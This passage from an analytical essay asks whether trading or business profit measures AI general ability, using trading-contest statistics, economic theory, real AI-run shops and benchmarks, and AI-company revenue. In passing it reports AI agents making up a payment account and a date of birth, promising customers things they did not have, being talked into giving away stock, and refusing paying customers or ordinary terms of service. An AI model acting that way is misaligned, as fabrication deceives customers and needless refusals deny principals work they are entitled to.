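Luck in the returns pushes correlations toward zero even if general ability really does help. The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between models:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(lasting variation / total variation).

For illustration, suppose the models' true yearly Sharpe ratios typically differ from their average by 1, which would be a large spread in skill. Suppose also that general ability has a correlation of 0.7 with those true ratios. If each model's luck is independent, a tester should expect to observe these correlations:

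| Length of test | Typical error in a measured Sharpe ratio | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 4.6 | 0.15 |
| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The small number of models adds to the uncertainty. With 21 models, an observed correlation of 0.054 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.5, a range that includes the 0.28 in the table. The Polymarket result is harder to reconcile with a strong positive correlation, though its range barely includes zero.

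Comparing two markets is noisier still because luck affects the results in both. With the same numbers, even if each model's true Sharpe ratio were identical in both markets, the expected correlation over 50 days would be only 0.17. So an observed correlation near zero doesn't show that trading skill fails to carry over between markets.

These studies are strong evidence against using short-run trading profit as a measure of general ability, but they don't show that general ability is useless in markets. Yu and colleagues argue that their models were not guessing. Delaying each model's decisions by several days reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2%, but a two-day delay raised returns on shares by 0.03%. The Polymarket result suggests that the models responded to current information, but most of them still lost money.

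Forecasting scores give a clearer picture of ability than trading profits because they compare each prediction with what happened, so they don't depend on how much the forecaster bet or whether share prices went up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs finished 0.26 points a question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

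Trading profit depends on forecasting more accurately than the market price, which reflects the work of many professionals. A trader who correctly thinks an event has a 70% chance has nothing to gain from betting on it if the price already implies 70%. ThinkAdvisor notes that most actively managed funds do worse than the market. Their managers have general intelligence, so failing to earn alpha is very weak evidence that an AI agent lacks it.

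### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

The problem may only be that contests are too short. Economists have long asked whether money in a market that runs long enough ends up with the people whose beliefs are most accurate. If it does, long-run profit would at least be a good measure of accuracy.

Armen Alchian's 1950 paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* explains why survival doesn't require foresight. In one example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. After a while, the only people still driving are on that road. An observer might call them wise, although they chose at random like everyone else. Alchian argued that businesses can also survive by luck, because their survival depends on the profit they make and not on how they came to make it.

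In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that investors can benefit from mistakenly underestimating risk. They hold more risky assets than they would if they judged the risk correctly, and risky assets pay more on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Shares return 6 points more than cash on average, with a volatility of 20%. For an investor who keeps a fraction f of their wealth in shares, typical long-run growth above the return on cash is about

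f × 6% − f² × 2%,

where the second term is the cost of volatility (half of 0.20², or 2%). A cautious investor who knows the true volatility puts 75% in shares and grows by 3.4% a year. An equally cautious investor who wrongly believes the volatility is 14% puts in 150%, partly with borrowed money, and grows by 4.5%. The investor with the wrong belief gets richer. The advantage has a limit, because at 300% growth falls to zero and beyond that it is negative.

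Lawrence Blume and David Easley reported the result most favourable to accurate traders in their 2006 paper *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*. They studied complete markets, where people can trade on every possible future event. In these markets, the traders with the most accurate beliefs end up with the money if everyone is equally patient and some further conditions hold, including a limit on total wealth in the economy.

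Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ana knows this and splits her money 60/40 between heads and tails. Ben thinks the coin is fair and splits his 50/50. Each time the coin lands heads, Ana's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each time it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Her average advantage per toss is

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020,

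or about 2%. Luck swamps this at first, and it takes about 390 tosses before her expected lead is two standard deviations.

Patience affects traders' wealth because they also spend money. If Ana spends 5% of her wealth between tosses and Ben spends 2%, she loses about 3.1% relative to him per toss, which is more than the 2% she gains from betting. Ben eventually has almost all the money despite being wrong about the coin. For AI agents, the cost of running the model has the same effect as spending.

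Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders cannot trade on every event. Real markets are incomplete, and traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive in them or even drive out traders with more accurate beliefs.

Even in their favourable case, profit would not measure generality. It would come from accurate estimates about the events people trade on, and a narrow program can make those. For example, a program that had only the coin's true odds would do just as well as Ana.

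### Better trading tests

The most useful improvement is to compare each agent with random choices. For every trade in the 91 runs, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The decisions of a model with no skill should average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and those in Wang's runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile, but six were below the 5th, so the results didn't clearly point to skill.

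This method uses much more information than the final balance does, because the runs contained 9,101 buys and sells. It also removes most of the market's effect, since the random stocks rise and fall in the same market. Simple strategies such as an index fund and a trend-following rule are also useful comparisons, for the same reason as the fixed script suggested for Vending-Bench.

Testers should also run each model many times. An average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies that a single run typically differs from the model's own average by about 4.6 points. If two models truly differ by 8.7 points, three runs of each are enough to make the difference about twice its uncertainty, but a 3-point difference takes about 19 runs of each.

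More runs in the same market remove only the luck that comes from the model's own randomness. If a model always prefers technology shares and those shares have a good year, all 19 runs will do well. Their average will precisely measure how that preference worked out that year.

Scoring the agent's work as well as its profit can help. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed five models through 30 days of simulated trading at live prices, in four set-ups. In each set-up, models overtook one another 19 to 29 times in the rankings by return, compared with 0 to 8 times in the rankings by how well they used tools, memory, rules and teamwork. A ranking that keeps changing within a month is a poor guide to an ability that stays the same. However, the stability of the other rankings doesn't prove that they measure the right thing, especially as other AI models did some of the grading.

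The remaining fix is to test each model in several markets, including ones that fall. Suppose an agent has the same true alpha, relative to its noise, in four markets, and its luck in each is independent of its luck in the others. One year in all four then provides as much evidence as four years in one. Markets that tend to move together provide less. For example, testing an agent on Bitcoin, Ethereum and four smaller cryptocurrencies would provide little more evidence than testing it on one of them.

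## What keeps a capable agent from making a profit

A capable agent can lose money because it has no bank account, runs out of cash a week too early or shares its customers with too many rivals, just as luck or rising prices can give an agent a profit it didn't earn. These false negatives matter because AI agents have run several real shops and online businesses in public, and most of them have lost money.

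### Signatures and accounts

No country's law treats an AI agent as a person. An agent can negotiate a lease or choose an employee, but a person or company has to sign the lease and employ the worker. A US bank must collect a name, address, identification number and date of birth before it opens an account for an individual, and a model has no date of birth.

At a shop that Andon Labs set up in San Francisco, an agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). When the agent decided in August that a worker should be dismissed, it could only recommend the dismissal. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

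If an agent fails because it can't legally sign a document, the failure is almost no evidence about its ability. A gifted 15-year-old might run a shop well, but in most places they couldn't sign the lease. A test can easily remove this obstacle by having a person sign any lawful document the agent asks for, without giving advice. Suleyman's test already works roughly this way.

### Starting money

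Most businesses have to spend money before they earn any, so a capable agent with a sound plan can fail because it starts with too little. Suppose an agent sells consulting. It spends $50 on each advertising campaign, and one campaign in ten brings in a client who pays $700. The plan is sound, because a campaign brings in $70 on average. With $300 the agent can afford six campaigns, and the chance that none of them brings in a client is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With $1,000 it can afford 20, and the chance falls to 12%. With $3,000 it can afford 60, and the chance is 0.2%.

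Economists have looked for this effect in people by studying inheritances, which give people money without making them more able. *What Makes an Entrepreneur?* (Blanchflower and Oswald, 1998) reported that people who had received an inheritance or gift were more likely to run their own business. Childhood psychological test scores were not strongly related to running one. *Sticking It Out* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1994) estimated that a $150,000 inheritance raised a sole proprietor's chance of staying in business by 1.3 percentage points and raised sales by almost 20% among those who stayed.

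Inheritances are an imperfect natural experiment, though. Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi found in 2004 that Americans who would later inherit money were also more likely to start a business before they received it, which the money can't have caused. Families that leave money probably differ in other ways too. Hurst and Lusardi also found that wealth made little difference to who started a business, except among roughly the richest 5%.

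A randomized experiment gives better evidence. Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff gave grants worth $100 or $200 to randomly chosen small firms in Sri Lanka. They estimated that the extra capital earned about 5% a month, far more than the interest on a loan, so many of these owners must have lacked money rather than good uses for it. The return was higher for more able owners, which suggests that ability adds more to profit when owners have some capital to work with. Returns also varied widely, and women's firms showed no gain.

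Lack of money therefore seems to hold back very small firms a good deal and ordinary firms in rich countries much less. An agent that starts with a few hundred dollars is closer to the Sri Lankan shopkeepers, but a small budget doesn't explain every failure. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents got $300 each and 72 hours, and none earned any revenue. They ran out of ideas, or of willingness to try them, long before they ran out of money. Together they spent only about $360 of their $2,100 on real transactions, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for over 40 hours straight.

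### Demand and time

An agent also needs customers who want what it sells during the test. A garden shop might make $4,000 a month in the four warm months and lose $1,500 a month in the other eight. It would make $4,000 over the year but fail a one-month test in eight of the twelve months.

Set-up costs have a similar effect. A business that costs $5,000 to open and then earns $500 a month shows a loss in any test shorter than ten months. A tester could lengthen the test, or auction the business at the end and add the sale price to the score, since a buyer would pay for expected future profits. The auction would add some noise, because few people have experience valuing such a new company.

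### Many copies of the same agent

Competition is a more basic obstacle, and a longer test doesn't remove it. Economic profit is revenue minus both ordinary costs and what the owner's time and money could have earned elsewhere. When a business earns an economic profit, others have a reason to enter the market, and their entry pushes prices down until that profit is close to zero.

Competition still leaves a human shopkeeper with an income. If shopkeepers could earn $50,000 in other jobs, competitors will stop entering once a shop makes about $50,000, because nobody wants to run one for less. An AI agent has no other job to go to and needs no salary, so competition between agents can push prices down until they barely cover the cost of running the model, leaving even accounting profit close to zero.

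Anyone with access to a model can run more copies of it, so this can happen quickly. Suppose several copies sell overnight translations. If they offer Q documents a day between them, the price is $100 − Q. Each document costs $20 to produce, and each copy has fixed costs of $100 a day. A copy that sells q documents while the others sell R earns

q × (100 − q − R − 20) − 100,

which is highest when q = (80 − R)/2. With n identical copies, each therefore sells 80/(n + 1) documents, and its daily profit is

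(80/(n + 1))² − 100.

| Copies in the market | Documents sold by each | Price | Daily profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $60 | $1,500 |
| 3 | 20 | $40 | $300 |
| 7 | 10 | $30 | $0 |
| 15 | 5 | $25 | −$75 |

The agent translates equally well in every row of the table. Customers are better off with 15 copies than with one, because they get 75 documents a day instead of 40 and pay less than half as much for each. But a tester who ran the first copy would record a profit of $1,500 a day, while a tester who ran the fifteenth would record a loss.

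In this example, each copy chooses how much to sell, and the market sets the price. If the copies set prices instead, two may be enough to remove the profit, because each can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the other.

A single clever agent could leave a crowded market for another, but copies of the same model, given the same instruction and information, will tend to choose the same alternative. To spread out, they would have to know about each other or choose partly at random. They could also agree to divide up the customers, but such agreements between competitors are usually illegal.

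### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, managed a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to the instructions quoted by Willison (2025), it was to make a profit from popular products bought from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web and keep notes, and people did the physical work.

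Anthropic's report on the first phase, *Project Vend: Can Claude run a small shop?*, shows the value of the business falling from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month. Most of the causes were poor judgment:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius did not take the offer.
- It bought metal cubes because employees asked for them and sold them for less than it had paid.
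- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees.
- For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

Claudius also faced some outside difficulties. It sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, and an office has a limited number of customers. But a competent shopkeeper would have stopped stocking the cola. The loss was therefore reasonably good evidence of a weakness in that model, though the evidence is now a year and a half old.

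The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database and a clearer record of what it had paid for its stock. Few weeks still ended in a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

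The models and the tools changed together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. If Anthropic is right about the procedures, part of the first phase's loss came from a lack of ordinary shop equipment, and any profit test that gives a model only basic tools will underrate it.

Better tools didn't protect the machine from people who set out to empty it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), another of these vending machines went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Most shops never face customers like that, so the bankruptcy overstates how badly the agent would do in ordinary trade. But the reporters only talked to the agent, and a person with common sense would have refused them.

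### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' Stockholm café, where Gemini agreed to the 99% discount, opened in April 2026 with a Gemini agent called Mona in charge. Within about a month, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget of over $21,000 (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Much of the spending went on one-time set-up costs.

Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blames needless supplies for the missing money. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. These were real mistakes, but such supplies cost hundreds of dollars, not many thousands. The other mistakes in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) were also too small to explain the loss. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without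 a stove, missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, and wasted $106 on delivery fees by placing ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. One of the first items on Mona's task list was a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of the budget, it would explain most of the missing money, and tenants usually get a deposit back.

The mistakes reveal more about Mona's ability than their cost suggests. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona repeated orders because earlier ones had dropped out of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Forgetting last week's orders is a general weakness that would also cause trouble in a hospital or a law firm.

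Set-up costs can't explain the café's later results. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) put the early crowds at 50 to 80 people a day.

Many of the early visitors were curious about the AI. In the first two weeks, one customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these deals made up more than a quarter of revenue for the period. Mona deserves some credit for making them, but a café with a human manager would probably not have received either offer.

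The early sales therefore overstated Mona's ability, and the later ones are harder to interpret. If a purchase averages $6, ten purchases bring in $60, while one barista working eight hours at $18 an hour costs $144. Nobody could make a profit at that level of sales by managing the stock better. A better manager might have kept more of the customers or advised closing the café. Only a comparison with a person running a similar café on a similar street would show how much of the loss was Mona's fault.

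### A shop in San Francisco

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, also opened in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna decides on stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring, and had spent about $13,000 by an early visit. Slashdot's September summary of a visit by the news site SFGate says the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses, but says the staff are satisfied.

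Some of the loss comes from commitments Luna can't change. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $6,900 a month before taxes. If the shop kept half of each sale after paying for the goods, it would need nearly $14,000 in monthly sales to cover wages alone, before paying rent, which is high in that part of San Francisco. Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay to protect them, which is a good reason, but it means Luna can't cut labor costs as an ordinary owner might.

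Luna caused other problems itself. It chose goods that customers didn't want. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also forgot the lateness policy it had written. By the time Luna fired the worker, they had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. This looks like the same weakness in memory that Mona showed, though the two ran on models from different developers.

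The shop may not be meant mainly to make a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. If so, Andon Labs gains publicity that doesn't appear in the shop's accounts, and it has less reason to fix the shop if its strangeness attracts coverage. The shop's profit would then be a poor measure of what Luna could do.

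### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, published on December 5, 2026, removes several of these obstacles in advance. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the models could start further agents to help them. They chose their own ideas. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours under these rules:

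- The models had to work without human help.
- They could not contact people who had not asked to hear from them.
- Refunds had to be easy.
- Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- The product had to be something a customer couldn't get by simply asking a chatbot.

The table divides the 15 losses by model. Total spending is revenue plus losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total spending | Average loss per business |
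|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, but an agent that left its $5,000 untouched would have beaten it by losing nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but more out of pessimism than from data.

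Ranking the models by the share of their spending they earned back would change the order. Claude earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent, Gemini 9 cents and Astra nothing. Someone choosing one of these models to run a business would probably pick Claude, even though it lost more than twice as much as Astra.

Andon Labs' results for individual businesses also show that the ranking means little. Claude's losses ranged from $95 to $503 and Astra's from $18 to $254. With five businesses each, the $113 gap between their averages is only about 1.3 times its uncertainty, so it could easily be chance. The gap between Astra and Gemini is about three times its uncertainty, but it mostly reflects how much they spent.

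Claude's business with the highest revenue also lost the most money. It printed funeral programmes on the day they were ordered, and spent $841 to make two sales worth $338 in total, a loss of $503. Another business sold four energy-code reports to builders for $316 in total and lost $134.

The rules and the short trial explain some of the losses. A new website rarely appears high in search results within three days, and the models couldn't write to strangers, so they had to advertise to find customers. All 12 sales came through Google ads. A human founder could have phoned potential customers, such as funeral homes. The trial also ran shortly before Christmas, which may have helped some ideas and hurt others.

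Faisal's advertising figures suggest that Claude also sold badly. It turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which at 4% would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640 in revenue. That is close to the $1,711 Claude spent, though more sales would also have raised costs somewhat. The difference in conversion rates is too large to be luck, but the comparison may be unfair to a three-day-old shop with no reviews.

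Astra spent too little on advertising, just $65 per business, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. Gemini promised customers things it did not yet have.

The losses also exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, which was slightly shorter, running seven agents cost about $2,800, or $400 each. A similar cost would more than triple the average loss of $183 per business in Make Me a Million-Bench, though this is only a rough guide because the two trials used different models. Including running costs could also change the ranking if one model generated far more reasoning tokens than the others.

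### Whether overcoming barriers is part of the test

A defender of the profit test can reply that real founders face all these difficulties and good ones deal with them. On this view, a general agent would raise money, hire people for what it can't do and pick a market with better prospects. If it just waits for customers and loses money, the loss is its own fault.

This is partly right. But Mona got electricity and internet connected, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, all barriers that stop many people. The models in Make Me a Million-Bench also chose their own businesses, so a poor choice counts against them. An agent with $1,000 could start with something that costs almost nothing to offer and use the first earnings to grow. Excusing an agent from all these tasks and decisions would make running a business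 a much less demanding test.

The reply works when more ability would get an agent past the barrier by lawful and honest means. It doesn't work when the law requires a person's signature. It also doesn't work for competition between copies, because making every copy more able improves each one's rivals equally. If the 15 copies in the translation example learned to produce a document for $10 instead of $20, each one's profit would rise by only about $7 a day, and they would still lose money.

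Refusals on principle are the hardest case for anyone defending profit as a proxy for intelligence. Some sign-up forms in Make Me a Million-Bench asked for a date of birth. Gemini twice entered a made-up one, while Claude refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". Both models can fill in a form. If the account behind the form was worth $200 in sales, a profit test would rate the honest model $200 lower for a reason unrelated to ability.

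The rules required the models to work without human help, so they were not supposed to ask their owner to fill in the form. Astra filed 21 requests for help despite this rule. Without the rule, it would usually be fair to argue that a more capable agent would have found an honest way around the form, such as asking its owner.

Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, which is harder to judge. OpenAI may have trained it not to enter agreements for other people, in which case its low sales partly reflect that policy. Or it may have shown poor judgment by failing to understand that running an online business for someone normally includes accepting such terms. The profit figure is the same either way, so a tester would have to read the logs, or give the model written permission to accept the terms and see whether it still refused.

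Some limits on agents protect other people. Willison (2026) objects that Mona's mistakes took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part. The police had to send back a drawing that came with a permit application, and suppliers got emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona needed to cancel an order. He thinks a human should check any action that affects outsiders. Such a check would slow an agent down and probably reduce its sales, without making it less capable.

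These cases suggest different changes to the test:

| Barrier | Could an abler agent get past it honestly? | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal signatures | No | A person signs lawful documents on request |
| Starting money | Partly, by borrowing or starting small | Repeat the test with more money |
| Weak demand or a bad season | Partly, by choosing another business | Use several starting dates |
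| Short trial | Only with a business that pays quickly | Run it longer, or auction the business at the end |
| Competing copies | No | Limit how many copies enter one market |
| Refusals on principle | No, if the rules leave no honest alternative | Report refusals separately from profit |

The most useful addition to Make Me a Million-Bench would be a human comparison group. Andon Labs could give 30 experienced founders $1,000 each and the same tools, rules and 77 hours as the models. If only two founders made a profit, an agent as good as the founders would fail about 93% of the time, and 15 such agents with independent luck would all fail about 36% of the time. The models' 15 losses would then be very weak evidence that they are worse than experienced founders at starting a business. If 20 founders made a profit, the same losses would be very strong evidence of this.

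## What the profits of AI companies say about their models

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic makes money by selling access to its models, whereas an agent in a profit test makes money by running a business. The developer's accounts therefore reflect its staff, suppliers, investors and competitors as well as its models. People still use those accounts as evidence about the models. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly signed an agreement that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI companies would be earning far more if their models were as capable as people.

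### The $100 billion threshold

The threshold comes from a business deal between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years it stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and that definition is hard to check. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is difficult to define, and that legal or ethical concerns can slow the use of a system that is capable enough.

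*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on an agreement OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

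There was a maximum because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. When it created a for-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that anything above the caps would go to its nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. The threshold is therefore a sum over investors:

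threshold = Σ (amount invested × cap).

Suppose one investor put in $100 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and another put in $10 billion with a cap of 9 times. They can receive at most $10 billion and $90 billion, so the threshold is $100 billion. If the second investor had accepted a cap of 4 times, the threshold would have been $50 billion, and the same models would have counted as AGI at half the profit. The threshold depends on how much investors put in and what caps they negotiated, not on any theory of intelligence.

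The profit-based definition of AGI makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft stood to lose its rights when AGI arrived, so it had good reason to want a guarantee that the technology would not legally count as AGI until it could pay investors what they were owed.

The agreement also didn't treat profit alone as enough to establish AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to a definition much like the charter's. Narrow systems could have met the profit requirement by itself. Alphabet, for example, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from search and advertising, which nobody calls AGI.

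The threshold would have been hard to apply even as an extra requirement. It depended on whether OpenAI's systems could generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast sales, prices and costs.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. A new agreement that month required an independent expert panel to verify any such announcement. OpenAI (2025) said that its revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to its confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But the companies didn't publish the panel's members or criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized.

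In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that this ended the AGI clause. Accountants can check the date and the dollar limit, so neither company needs to define intelligence to determine when the payments end.

### Patel's argument from low revenue

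The other common argument runs in the opposite direction, from a lack of money to a lack of ability. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses revenue instead of profit. That is a sensible choice, because revenue doesn't fall when a company spends more on research. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. A model as capable as these workers would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a company's messages and files within minutes, and share what it learned with its copies.
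3. Hiring a person is also risky, because it is hard to tell in advance who is good. A company that has found a good model can run another copy of it.
4. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so they would quickly spend trillions on such a model.
5. AI companies' revenue is a tiny fraction of that, so their models must lack important abilities.

Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He recalls a dinner where a biologist said part of her work was looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel argues that the biologist doesn't need a new training programme each time a laboratory prepares its slides differently. Jobs contain hundreds of small tasks like this, and training a separate model for each would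 cost too much.

Patel also points out that developers pay other companies to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that most of this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. He accepts that, for common tools, it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it, but says that most jobs also need a lot of knowledge specific to one company.

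Patel's argument is about generality in the sense used here, since a system that needs separate training for each task can't handle unfamiliar ones well. But he also uses revenue to revise his definition of AGI, writing that his earlier idea of it must have been too narrow because AI companies aren't earning trillions. Someone who reasons this way can't use revenue as independent evidence of generality. If low revenue always means that the definition left something out, no model with low revenue could ever count as general.

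### Other reasons for low revenue

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known argument for slow adoption, came out some months before Patel's essay. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. The last step depends on how fast people and organizations change. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

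Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope" and borrows a reply from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants quickly find work in a new economy, so a human-level AI should be able to do the same.

The comparison works well for a job like freelance programming, where a customer can check the result and nobody asks for a licence, but badly for medicine, where an experienced foreign doctor may have to spend years requalifying. An immigrant can also sign a contract and take legal responsibility for mistakes, which no AI agent can do. A human-level model would probably be adopted very quickly in some kinds of work and slowly in others.

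Revenue also depends on the product around a model. A programmer gets much more use from a model that can open files, run code and fix its own errors than from the same model in a chat window. An AI company that builds a tool to let its model do these things can raise its revenue sharply without changing the model. Defenders of Patel's argument could say that a truly general model would build the tool itself. This is partly right, but a customer would still have to give the model access to its files.

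A shortage of computers also limits how much a developer can earn. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. To earn $1 trillion a year at the same prices and efficiency, it would need about 15 times as much computing power. It was already short of capacity, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how much it spent on expensive short-term contracts. No developer had enough computing power that autumn to serve all the world's offices, however good its model was.

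### The gap in late 2026

Patel wrote that revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, or 10,000 times. That looks exaggerated even for the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) says that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year, which implies about $3.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was then $1.4 billion. Taking $30 trillion as an example of "tens of trillions", the gap looks like this:

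| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Both, at a yearly rate | about $20 billion | $108 billion |
| $30 trillion in wages, divided by the yearly rate | about 1,500 | about 280 |

The gap shrank more than fivefold in a year, and it would be smaller still with Google and the other developers included. Yearly rates based on one quarter can mislead when revenue is changing this fast, and so can companies' own projections. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

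This growth seems to strengthen part of Patel's argument. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while laws, licences and office routines changed much less, so better models and products are the likelier causes. Missing abilities were therefore probably holding revenue back in 2025. The growth also shows that companies can adopt AI quickly when it is useful to them.

However, much of Anthropic's growth fits the slow-adoption view too. According to Landymore, the company won its corporate customers with coding tools. Programmers already work on computers and can test the results at once, so Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect them to adopt AI quickly. Heavily regulated work, such as medicine, would be a better test of the two explanations. Low revenue from medicine would suggest slow adoption if models did as well as doctors in blind comparisons, and missing ability if they did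 badly.

The remaining factor of 280 is much weaker evidence than it seems, because revenue is a price multiplied by a quantity. $108 billion is 0.36% of $30 trillion. Each of these invented cases would produce that revenue:

- Models do 0.36% of all knowledge work and charge as much as people.
- Models do 7.2% of it and charge 5% as much.
- Models do 36% of it and charge 1% as much.

The third case would change the economy enormously, yet produce the same revenue as the first. Companies would probably buy far more AI labour if it were that cheap, as Patel could reply, but at 1% of the human price they would have to buy 100 times as much work as people do now before their spending matched today's wages. So even a model that could do every office job might never earn its developer anything close to the wage bill. To judge ability from sales, one would need to know how much work the models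 do and what kinds of work it is.

### One quarter at Anthropic

Profit is even harder to interpret, as Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show. The figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, except for the adjusted profits, which are calculated from the margins she gives.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
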